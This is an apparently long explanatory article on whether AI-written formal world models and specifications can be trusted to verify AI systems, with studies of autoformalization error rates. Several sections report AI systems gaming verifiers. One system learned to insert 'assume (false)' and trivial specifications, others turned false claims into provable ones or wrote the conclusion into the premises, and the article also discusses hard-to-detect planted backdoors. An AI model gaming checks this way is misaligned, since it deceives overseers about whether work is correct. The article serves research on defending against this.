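An AI system that writes models could, like the altered compiler, hide a flaw from people who inspect it. People can't read its intentions from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a developer could plant a back door in an AI model that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger. If such a system helps to train or check its successor, it might pass on a flaw that appears in no document.

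Unlike compiler output, which few people can read, an AI-written world model can be a short text in a language designed for human readers. The verifier works from that same text, so nothing can slip in through a further translation. This makes AI-written models easier to check than Thompson's compiler, provided the reader knows enough about the subject to notice what is missing. Programmers addressed Thompson's problem by rebuilding the compiler with a second one, and a similar remedy exists for models.

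A long record of accurate predictions makes it less likely that a model contains a serious accidental error. The record is much weaker evidence against a planted error, which may have no effect until the moment it is useful to whoever planted it.

### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects to the design even if nobody plants an error. He sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties we want to the specification, the implementation and reality. With a world model, a specification and a verifier, he says, "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

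He also objects that the weights of modern AI models are far too large for verification tools. This objection is weaker against the guaranteed-safe design, in which the verifier can check each output of the AI system without looking inside it.

Verifying AI with a model that AI wrote does move the problem from the AI system to the model, but that is progress if the problem is easier to solve there. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable model of an environment may be easier to produce than a readable description of the AI system acting in it. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, and Euclid's axioms are much simpler than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. Dalrymple and colleagues regard whether the model is easier to produce as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

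It is clearly possible to write an adequate model of the tank, but it may not be possible for the human body. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He describes this as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unidentified. If he is right, no human or AI can write an adequate model, and the question of circularity hardly arises. Other sceptics extend this doubt to most of the dangers that people hope to prevent with formal proofs, since nearly all of those dangers involve human bodies, minds or societies.

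Defenders reply that the machine doesn't need a model of which DNA is harmful. It can have a gatekeeper, a simple program that releases an output only after checking a proof that the output meets the specification. The specification might allow only sequences from a list that a biosafety board has approved. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, make a similarly limited claim when they propose synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because such a specification needs a much smaller world model, which covers the machine and the list but not human cells. People supply the knowledge of what is harmful through the list, and the machine refuses many harmless sequences that nobody has reviewed.

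Dalrymple and colleagues' more general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions and that they state theirs. That doesn't answer the circularity objection by itself, because written assumptions help only if someone other than their author examines them. The paper notes that in other safety-critical industries, developers have to set out the premises behind their safety calculations, and regulators and the public can challenge them. If outsiders with their own knowledge of the subject examine an AI-written model in this way, premise 3 is false.

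### How much is the probability bound worth?

One could also accept that the model may be wrong and quantify that uncertainty, as Dalrymple and colleagues do with their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps.

The proof applies as long as the model is right at every step. The chance of this is the chance that the model is right at the first step, times the chance that it is right at the second step given that it was right at the first, and so on. If each factor is at least 1 − ε, the product of all n factors is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.37. So if each step lasts one minute and the model is 99.9% reliable at each step, the guaranteed chance that the proof still applies after about 17 hours is only 37%.

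The phrase "given that it was right" is essential, as we can see by comparing three ways in which a model might go wrong.

| How the model goes wrong | ε | n | Value of (1 − ε)ⁿ | Actual chance that the model is right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh, independent 0.1% risk each minute | 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| Exactly one bad minute, at a random time in the 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | 0% |
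| A 5% chance of being wrong at every step, and otherwise always right | 0.05 | 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

If exactly one of the 1,000 minutes is bad, for example because a worker shuts the drain once for maintenance, each minute taken alone has a 0.1% risk. But if the first 999 minutes pass without the interruption, it is certain to come in the last one. The formula's condition fails, and its figure of 37% is far too optimistic.

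The permanent error is more like the valve delay, which the model either includes or omits. The 5% risk arises only once, when somebody writes the model, and a model that is right at the first step stays right. The formula is still valid here, but it is useless because its single ε has to cover the worst step, so it counts the same 5% a hundred times.

We can repair this by separating two kinds of risk. If p is the chance that the model has a permanent error, and ε is the risk per step when it has none, the bound becomes (1 − p)(1 − ε)ⁿ. With p = 5% and a one-in-a-million risk each minute, the bound is about 95% for a day and 56% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This reduces n, but even a one-minute deployment can't raise the bound above 95%. Verifying again with the same model doesn't reduce p.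 Only new evidence about the model can do that, such as data from monitoring the running system.

Many users can also share the same permanent error. Suppose forty plants each have a different model, each with an independent 5% chance of a permanent error. On average, two plants have a faulty model, and it is very unlikely that all forty do. If they all use one model with the same 5% chance of error, the average is still two, but there is a 5% chance that all forty plants have the fault.

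If the AI system that wrote the model also estimates these risks, we can trust the estimates only as much as we trust that system, so the verification is circular again. The alternative is to estimate the risks from observations. If errors are independent, it takes about three million minutes (5.7 years) without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million per minute. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars. A million safe miles suggest that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions, and people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

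Such a record gives some information about ε but very little about p, since a mistake about a rare storm may not show up for decades. To estimate p, we would need to know how often AI systems write models with serious permanent errors. Most of the AI-written game models that Djaffal and colleagues examined did not match the reference. Not every mismatch would affect safety, and results for game models may not apply to models of water tanks, but a p of 5% would be hard to defend without much more checking.

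### What the Safeguarded AI programme now plans

The British agency ARIA has funded this approach since 2024, though its plans have changed a lot. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. When Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director, he argued in t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* that advanced systems are so complex that there is no alternative to using AI to protect against AI. If he is right, we need a way out of the circle, but his argument doesn't provide one. The programme's answer at the time was that people would check whether the AI's safety checks were correct.

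By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One was to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Operators had not been using this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees. Another team, described on Ammann's programme page, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. If the team used the interviews to build and check its models, we have a reason to believe the models that doesn't depend on trusting any AI.

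In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple told the agency that he would probably have selected no team, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default as leading AI models improved. The programme later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

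In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She wants people and AI to develop world models together, with tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools should let a small human team steer, audit and trust the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. This falls short of Level 3 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, which requires a full audit by domain experts, and it depends on how the parts the team reviews are chosen. If AI chooses them, the team is relying on AI to recognise its own doubtful assumptions.

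These changes both strengthen and weaken the circularity objection. Without a specialised AI, the author of a world model and the system that people want to verify are both more likely to be general-purpose models from a leading developer, so they are more likely to be siblings. But world models are easier to write for cybersecurity than for hospitals or power grids, because people designed the computers and wrote manuals for them. The programme's 2026 funding call also had a track for adversarial evaluation, and a successful attack is evidence against a model no matter who wrote it.

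In a recent Google DeepMind project, for example, AI agents proved that the compiled code for the messaging app Signal's encryption matches its specification, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes. The agents first wrote a world model for the code, made up of formal definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs programs. They then wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the code against these definitions. The work took four weeks, according to a November 2026 report in Punjabi by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

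This is less circular than it could be, because the agents were modelling the environment of a program they had not written. People and AI wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed each one. The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved that both buggy versions were insecure. This test gives evidence about the model that doesn't depend on trusting its author, but it covers only known bugs.

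The agents flagged one percent of the codebase for people to check. Lean can recheck every line of the proofs, but the definitions of the processor could still contain a mistake if the agents misunderstood an instruction and so had no reason to flag it. Engineers could look for such a mistake by running the instruction on a real chip and comparing the result with the definition.

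## How often does AI write formal statements that pass the checker but say the wrong thing?

To bound how far we can trust a world model, we need to estimate p, the chance that the model contains a permanent error. But most researchers have measured only how often AI gets the meaning of a single specification or theorem wrong. The error rates they report range from under 1% to about 25%, depending on the task, the AI system and how the formal text was judged. The checker can't verify that the text has the right meaning. Every study therefore needs another way to judge it, such as a human reader, a set of test cases or a second language model, and these methods also produce errors.

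### Specifications for short programs

In *vericoding*, a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in Lean and in Dafny and Verus, two languages for writing programs that a verifier can check. Language models had written many of these specifications from English documentation or translated them from one formal language into another. For each language and source of problems, the researchers read five randomly chosen solutions that the verifier had accepted. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

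Amster and Baker give an example of a weak specification for sorting, which requires only that the output list be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it.

The figures of 9% and 15% come from at most 125 solutions, all for tasks that an AI had solved. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so solved tasks probably include more weak specifications than the benchmark as a whole. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources, including ones that people had left incomplete. The 15% figure is more relevant to AI, because language models did the translating.

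Checking existing code is harder, because the code may be wrong and the AI reads it while writing the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models, with extended reasoning switched off, received each contest problem with one of the programs and no hint about whether it was right.

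A verifier should reject a buggy program if the specification is faithful, but it can also reject one because the specification is nonsense. The researchers therefore ran the buggy programs on up to 40 test cases each. They counted a specification as faithful if the verifier rejected the program and the specification ruled out more than 40% of the runs that gave wrong answers. The table shows what happened to the 903 buggy programs.

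| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification has invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Verifier rejects the program, specification is faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Verifier rejects the program, specification is wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Verifier accepts the program, specification follows the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Verifier accepts the program, specification is too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
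| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

Each language model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the buggy programs. Error laundering is possible when the verifier accepts the buggy program, which happened for 17% of GPT-5.4-mini's valid specifications, 13% of DeepSeek's and 5% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model wrote complicated specifications that the tests often couldn't classify. People who labelled 50 specifications from each model agreed only moderately with the automatic labels. The rates might be lower with extended reasoning switched on.

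One of the correct programs shows how easily a specification can pass if the AI copies it from the code. The contest problem describes a series of diamond shapes that starts with a single cell, and each later shape adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. The program computes the number of cells in the n-th shape as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that required the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier accepted it immediately. Given the problem as well, it wrote a specification in which the n-th shape has 4(n − 1) more cells than the one before. The verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula matches this definition, because the proof requires induction.

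The step-by-step version expresses what the contest asked for. The copied formula only restates what the program computes, so it would have passed just as easily if the program had used a wrong formula. For the 500 correct programs, the verifier accepted 23% of the specifications that the language models wrote from code alone and 18% of those they wrote from code and problem together. An engineer who keeps whatever verifies will therefore tend to keep specifications copied from the code.

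### Theorem statements

Theorem statements are easier to test, since there is no code to copy and the English original is usually short and exact. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled in Lean and two language models from different families both classified it as matching the original. In a random audit, this criterion gave the same result as the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases.

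Their own system, an agent with access to tools, produced a translation that compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements, but only 57.7% passed the full test. People reviewed every rejected translation and confirmed a real error in 23.8% of the statements, so more than a quarter of the translations that compiled were wrong.

Feedback from the checker was part of the reason. An AI gets more of its translations to compile when it can see Lean's error messages and try again, and this accounted for most of the agent's advantage in compiling. Nearly half of the translations gained this way failed the test for meaning. In the study of C programs, letting GPT-5.5 revise its specifications after feedback raised its successes on correct programs from 110 to 166, but its successes on buggy programs fell from 256 to 251. The two other language models did improve on buggy programs after revision.

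The newest models do far better. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judges rejected 54 of these models' 454 translations, but a review found errors in only 4 of the 54. Four errors in 454 translations is a rate under 1%, the lowest in any of these studies. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did the review, so it was partly grading its own work, although the researchers had validated this review method against human labels. The review also covered only rejected translations, so it could not find errors that the judges had accepted.

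Systems trained specifically for formalization make more mistakes. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) report in *The Faithfulness Gap* that 19% of one leading system's translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. They sort such changes into four types: reversing the order of "for every" and "there exists", leaving out a premise, generalising the conclusion, and changing the type of a quantity, for example from real numbers to fractions. These types cover 94% of the human-labelled cases in a pilot study of 400 translations.

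If the AI leaves out a premise, the formal statement claims more than the original did, so a proof of it still proves what the engineer wanted. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" can be more dangerous. "There is a drain setting that prevents overflow in every storm" is useful to someone who must choose a setting in advance. "For every storm there is a drain setting that prevents overflow" is weaker, and a proof of it doesn't help an operator who can't predict the storm.

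Comparing a translation with a reference answer can be misleading because the reference itself can be wrong. *Ground False* describes an audit of 367 reference formalizations from ProofNet, a widely used collection of university mathematics problems. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and another 100 were not false but differed in meaning from the original problem. An AI that translated these problems correctly would therefore disagree with the reference in 56% of the audited cases. A prover might expose the 104 false statements, since they cannot be proved. The other 100 are more dangerous because an AI may well prove them and seem to have solved the original problem.

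*ProofGate* examines 635 published proofs by two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. Lean's kernel accepted all 635. But on one set of competition problems, a text-similarity program flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items as not matching the problem. Text similarity is a crude test of meaning, though the figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts found by hand in other work. DeepSeek seems to have proved exactly the statements it received, so the mismatches would be in the formal statements, not the proofs.

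### How a false claim becomes a true theorem

An engineer may ask an AI to formalize a safety claim that is false. A faithful translation would also be false, and the attempt to prove it would fail. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims stay false when AI translates them.

Cornish and colleagues started with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions, all steps that people had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 altered each step slightly to make it false, and three language models judged that this had worked in 97.8% of cases. Eight AI systems translated the original and altered steps into Lean. A separate prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translation couldn't have been faithful. The researchers call this *silent correction*. Their test doesn't need a human or a language model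 to compare the meaning of a step with that of its translation.

Four of the eight systems were specially trained for formalization, and all four silently corrected false steps at high rates. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the difference is probably a side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean proofs, which gives them practice at writing provable statements but very little at writing false ones.

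One altered step involves a number x, about 1.46, for which 3ˣ = 5. The alteration changed a 45 in the original step to 51. Kimina, one of the specialised systems, correctly declared x to be a real number when it translated the original, but declared it a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) when it translated the altered step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the premise of the formal statement can never be true and the proof is vacuous. A reader could easily miss the cause, the declared type of a single variable.

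The same thing could happen with the tank. Suppose an engineer wrongly claims that the tank cannot overflow in a storm. If the translation limits storm inflow to 8 units a minute, the claim becomes provable, and the engineer never finds out that it was false.

The test gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses every translation that turns a true statement into a different true statement, and a stronger prover may settle cases that this one can't. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

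### Does the AI model the system or a textbook version of it?

World models are larger than theorem statements, and they describe systems that behave independently of the model. Software is the easiest real system to test them on, because anyone can run it and record what it does. Cheng and colleagues had AI systems write TLA+ models of eleven pieces of software and compared each model with logs of the software running. The model should allow every state change in the logs. *Conformance* is the share of the software's actions that pass this test. The researchers also counted how many required properties hold in the model, such as only one thread holding a lock at a time.

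The table shows the results for an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 and translated the code statement by statement. Etcd is a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several computers.

| Test of the AI-written model | Spinlock | Etcd's version of Raft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | 100% | 100% |
| Actions that run without errors | 100% | 67% |
| Conformance with the logs | 100% | 15% |
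| Required properties that hold | 100% | 92% |

In the Etcd model, 92% of the required properties held, but the model matched only 15% of what the software did. Someone who saw only the property checks might conclude that Etcd is nearly free of faults, even though the checks tested a model that mostly didn't match it. This was still the best result for Etcd in 2025. When the agent used the same language model but could write the formal model as it liked, conformance was about 8%.

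*Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, an article from SIGOPS, a professional association for operating-systems researchers, gives later results for eleven newer language models. They score close to 100% on syntax but average around 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties. Those averages cover all eleven systems and use a revised conformance test, so we can't compare them directly with the figures for Etcd.

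The article's writers, who also helped build the benchmark, had asked Claude to model Etcd's code several months earlier. The model looked polished, and the checker ran it, but it was the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd. Language models have seen nearly every published example of TLA+, so asking them for a Raft model mostly tests their memory.

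Claude Sonnet wrote a model of ZooKeeper's leader election that handles repeated votes incorrectly. In ZooKeeper, each server records the votes of the others, and a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The model keeps both votes, a common pattern in textbooks on formal methods. It can therefore enter a state with two votes from one server, which never occurs in ZooKeeper. It also lacks the real state, which contains only the new vote, so it isn't a sound over-approximation, and a property proved for the model may not hold for ZooKeeper.

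The other mistake concerns election rounds. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves up to round 2 and then processes the message. The AI-written model lets a server process messages only from its own round or an earlier one, so it rules out something that happens in every election. An extra vote might at least cause a false alarm, but this mistake could hide any bug that appears after a server catches up.

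Better tools may largely solve the problem for software. According to the article, general coding agents are already good at modelling real systems, and the team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and properties. The same team develops the agent and the benchmark, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. Full marks also mean only that the model agrees with the logs. In one run, the logs did not include a particular lock operation, so the test could not check how the model handled it.

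### From theorems and software to the physical world

None of these studies had an AI write a model of a hospital or a power grid. The closest result is from Djaffal and colleagues, in which most of the AI-written models of games did not match the reference. Games are a favourable case because their rules can be written out completely.

Reviewers who disagree about a translated theorem can check it against the English original. A world model of the tank has to be checked against the tank itself. The plant description left out the valve delay, so even a perfect translation of it would have too. Translation error rates therefore don't count mistakes that were already in the source.

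The same gap appears in work on legal rules, perhaps the nearest thing to a written description of a social system. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* describes a test on two Texas statutes, the Transportation Code and the Parks and Wildlife Code, without reference answers. A language model formalizes a passage, translates it back into English and formalizes it again, and a logic tool checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Equivalence is some evidence that the formalization is faithful. However, a world model of a road also has to allow for what drivers actually do, which even a perfect formalization of the Transportation Code would not describe.

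For software, logs can replace a reference answer. Adding Etcd to the benchmark took one researcher four days, and most of the work of adding a system is making it log what it does. Engineers could also record a tank's behavior with a level meter. A hospital keeps records too, but nobody can rerun it a thousand times or trigger a rare emergency to see what happens.

A hospital doesn't have source code either. Cheng and colleagues tried an agent that saw only a system's logs and had to work out the model from them, which is close to what a scientist does with a natural system. In 2025, none of the models it wrote passed the basic test of running without errors. Newer AI systems would probably do better, but this is the only SysMoBench experiment in which the AI had no source code to translate.

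Larger world models are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each definition has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a model with 100 definitions has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, since even the crude three-band model of the tank supports the proof. But someone has to work out which ones, and that is slow even in mathematics. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts spent about eight person-months marking where formal texts, including the relevant definitions, did and didn't match their sources. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue that research on formalization should move from single statements to whole theories, which would bring the tests closer to the size of a world model.

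The tendency to reproduce a textbook seems the most likely of these findings to carry over. Textbooks describe drains that open at once, and clinical guidelines describe treatment as it should go. An AI that learned from them could write a model of a hospital that is consistent, readable and close to the guidelines, but wrong about what happens on a night shift when two nurses are missing.

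## Can a language model find the mistakes in its own formal output?

A language model can find many of its own mistakes, but which ones depends on what it compares its text with. A verifier compares a program and its proof with a specification, so its error messages help a language model correct bad syntax, wrong types and failed proofs. A wrong meaning can be found only by comparing the formal text with the original request. Language models can make this comparison, but in published experiments they have missed from about 4% to about 60% of the wrong statements.

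### What a verifier's error messages can repair

When a Verus program fails verification, the verifier reports the line and the reason, such as a loop that breaks its invariant or a counter that may exceed the largest number the computer can store. It also reports how many functions it verified. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses this output to score unfinished programs. The score is the number of verified functions, minus penalties for errors and warnings, divided by the total number of functions. The system writes several revisions of each unfinished program, uses the scores to choose which to develop further, and stops when one verifies or it reaches a limit.

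With this search, Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, solved 32.9% of a set of verified programming tasks. Without the search, it solved 27.1% by writing fresh attempts, and adding more attempts had stopped helping. People wrote the specifications for this test, so apart from a few known loopholes in Verus, the language model could pass only by writing better code and proofs.

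The same feedback could help with the tank proof. If an AI proposed 95 as the invariant, the verifier would reject it and the AI would try a higher number, such as 98. But the feedback would not reveal the missing valve delay.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors remain after this kind of repair. AI agents wrote Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The agents could run the verifier repeatedly, within a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and could try their specifications on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification should accept.

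The researchers then ran a larger set of hidden tests, including some that a correct specification should reject. To test each specification on real inputs and outputs, they compiled it into an ordinary program that returns yes or no. Many of the wrong outputs came from "hacks", in which contestants write an input designed to break someone else's program.

GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems, but both accepted and rejected everything they should for only 57.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six language models, the figures were 82.4% and 77.8%. The sample cases couldn't reveal a specification that accepts too much.

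One of the problems asks for four sticks from a list that form a rectangle whose squared perimeter is as small as possible relative to its area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this measure but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. The model usually understood the problems it specified incorrectly. Among 187 such problems with a single right answer for each input, it wrote correct Python programs for 153.

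### When a system learns to satisfy the verifier

If one AI system writes the code, the proof and the specification, it can make a failed verification succeed by weakening the specification. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they accumulate if the system keeps whatever passes verification and learns from it, even if it has no intention to cheat.

Aggarwal and colleagues saw this happen. Few Verus programs are public, so their system translated Dafny programs into Verus, specifications included, and used its verified translations as examples for the next round. When the researchers switched off the filters that normally screen these translations, the system started using "assume (false)", a debugging statement that makes any program pass, for the same reason that contradictory assumptions about the drain can prove anything about the tank. At first only one translation contained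 the statement, but that translation then served as an example, and soon the system was using the statement in all of them. When the statement was forbidden, the system switched to trivial specifications and a debugging feature that permits infinite loops.

AlphaVerus normally has three defences. It searches the text for known loopholes such as "assume (false)". It has a language model compare each translation with the Dafny original. It also has a language model try to satisfy the new specification with a very simple program, such as one that returns an empty array, and discards the specification if Verus accepts that program.

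This last defence would catch the error in the sorting specification from the previous section, which a program can satisfy by returning an empty list. The verifier checks the trivial program against the specification, so a language model is needed only to think of that program. But this check can miss subtler errors. Another Codeforces problem asks for all the whole numbers in an interval to be split into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. The simplest program pairs each number with its neighbour, which is a correct answer, so the fact that it passes doesn't reveal the error. A contestant's hack exposed it with an output that paired 3 with 6.

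Engineers could test a world model in a similar way, by asking the verifier to approve a controller that should obviously fail. If a tank model mistakenly let no water in, the verifier would approve a controller that never opens the drain, revealing the mistake. This test would not catch the missing valve delay, because the tank in that model still overflows if nobody opens the drain.

Training can also reward a system for wrong translations that pass automated checks. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate mathematics problems into Lean. In the first stage, a translation earned one point for compiling and one point if another language model judged its meaning to be right, so a translation that compiled but that the judge marked wrong still earned half the points. The second stage trained the system to prefer, among translations that had passed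 both checks, those that an automatic prover could prove. If the judge overlooks a mistake that makes a problem easier, this stage rewards the mistake. Cornish and colleagues found that specialised systems often turn false claims into provable ones, and they suspected a similar cause.

Yu and colleagues describe an extreme case from Kimina, one of these specialised systems. The problem was to prove that a sequence satisfying a certain equation is arithmetic, meaning that it changes by the same amount at each step. Kimina's translation listed "the sequence is arithmetic" among the premises, so the proof is immediate and Lean would accept it.

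### Asking a language model to judge its own specification

The simplest way to check whether a formal text matches the request is to show a language model both and ask whether they agree. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex do this for 527 of its own specifications, all of which compiled. The researchers' tests had found errors in 191 of them. The model approved 49 of these, about a quarter, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test.

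This kind of self-review is useful. Of all the specifications, 36% were wrong, compared with 14% of the 359 that the model approved. But a 14% chance of a permanent error would be far too high for a safety guarantee, even if a world model depended on only one approved specification. The true error rate may be higher, because the tests can miss errors.

Amster and Baker suggest that a direct judge misses so much because its input includes the request, which describes what the formal text is supposed to say. If the request is to sort a list, the judge will tend to interpret the specification as requiring sorting whether or not it does.

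### Clover and the idea of reconstruction

One remedy is to hide the request from the model that reads the formal text. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for Dafny. The system takes a program, its formal specification and a short English description, and checks each pair in both directions, for six checks in total. One check is ordinary verification of the program against the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 is given only one text and reconstructs another from it, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. It compares programs by running them on the same inputs, specifications by having Dafny try to prove them equivalent, and English descriptions by asking GPT-4.

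On a set of textbook programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and rejected all of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing human-written collection. Reconstructing the program from the specification guards against weak specifications, because a specification that omits too much doesn't determine what the program should do.

The English check alone was much less reliable. According to Amster and Baker, a single run accepted all 60 correct examples but rejected only 40% to 70% of the incorrect ones in each class. Clover's perfect record on wrong programs therefore came from combining the checks, some of which run code. A world model of a hospital has no program to run, so only the checks between the English text and the formal text apply to it.

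### How claimcheck compares two English texts

Amster and Baker's tool, claimcheck, which they published in October 2026, develops the English check into a separate method with two steps:

1. A translator, which is a language model, receives the formal text and the definitions needed to read it. It writes in plain English what the text guarantees, without seeing the request. Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language in this way is called back-translation.
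2. A judge, which is another language model, receives the request and the translator's description, but not the formal text. It decides whether the two express the same guarantee, and if they don't, it names the difference.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of a list, but the formal specification describes the list without its last element. The translator describes the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the judge rejects the specification because this is the wrong end. Dafny would verify a program that removed the wrong element, because that program would meet the specification.

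Amster and Baker tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request and a formal text. The formal texts are in Dafny or in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The wrong pairs came from altering correct ones, for instance by negating a theorem or changing a number. All 182 wrong pairs in Dafny still pass verification.

A judge could score well by spotting signs of editing, without understanding the texts. About a third of the pairs are therefore controls, in which the formal text was rewritten without changing its meaning, for example by replacing a statement P with "it is not the case that not P". The correct verdict on a control is still that the texts agree. For Dafny and Lean, a machine proved each rewrite equivalent to the original.

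Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful texts the method accepted and the percentage of wrong texts it rejected. Guessing would score 50. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and claimcheck's translator was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the request with the formal text | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
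| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the plain judge. But Claimcheck's judge also had a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors, so the informed judge in the second row is the fairer comparison. Claimcheck gained 4.2 to 6.0 points over that judge.

Most of the gain came from raising fewer false alarms about faithful texts. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of wrong statements, while the informed judge rejected 95.9%. Claimcheck did slightly better than the informed judge on Dafny and slightly worse on Isabelle and Rocq. Missed errors are more dangerous than false alarms here, so the informed judge seems the safer filter for Lean even though its average is lower.

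Amster and Baker also changed one part of the design at a time:

- When the translator could see the request, the average fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of wrong texts that claimcheck rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which is what one would expect if the translator's description had begun to echo the request.
- When the judge could see the formal text as well as the description, the average fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points, because the judge objected to more faithful texts.
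- When the judge saw the formal text and there was no description at all, the average fell by a further 2.8 to 6.0 points.

The benefit depends heavily on the judge. Amster and Baker tried three other judges with the version of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formal text. Compared with a plain judge, this version gained 18.6 to 25.2 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.2 to 27.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 0.6 to 3.9 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 as a plain judge. Part of the gain came from the list of harmless rewrites and typical errors that this version includes. Compared with the same judge given only the list, it gained 3.6 to 13.1 points with Luna and 1.0 to 27.0 with DeepSeek, and its scores with Gemini were within a point. The back-translation seems to compensate for a weak judge, and it may matter little as judges improve. The experiment didn't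 include the fully blind version, which had done better with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The errors in this test were also easier to find than many real ones. In Isabelle, 92% of the wrong statements were the negation of the right one, and in Rocq 83% were. People wrote the original formal texts, which were then altered using fixed rules. A model's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible than a reversed theorem, because they come from a misreading that the model treated as correct.

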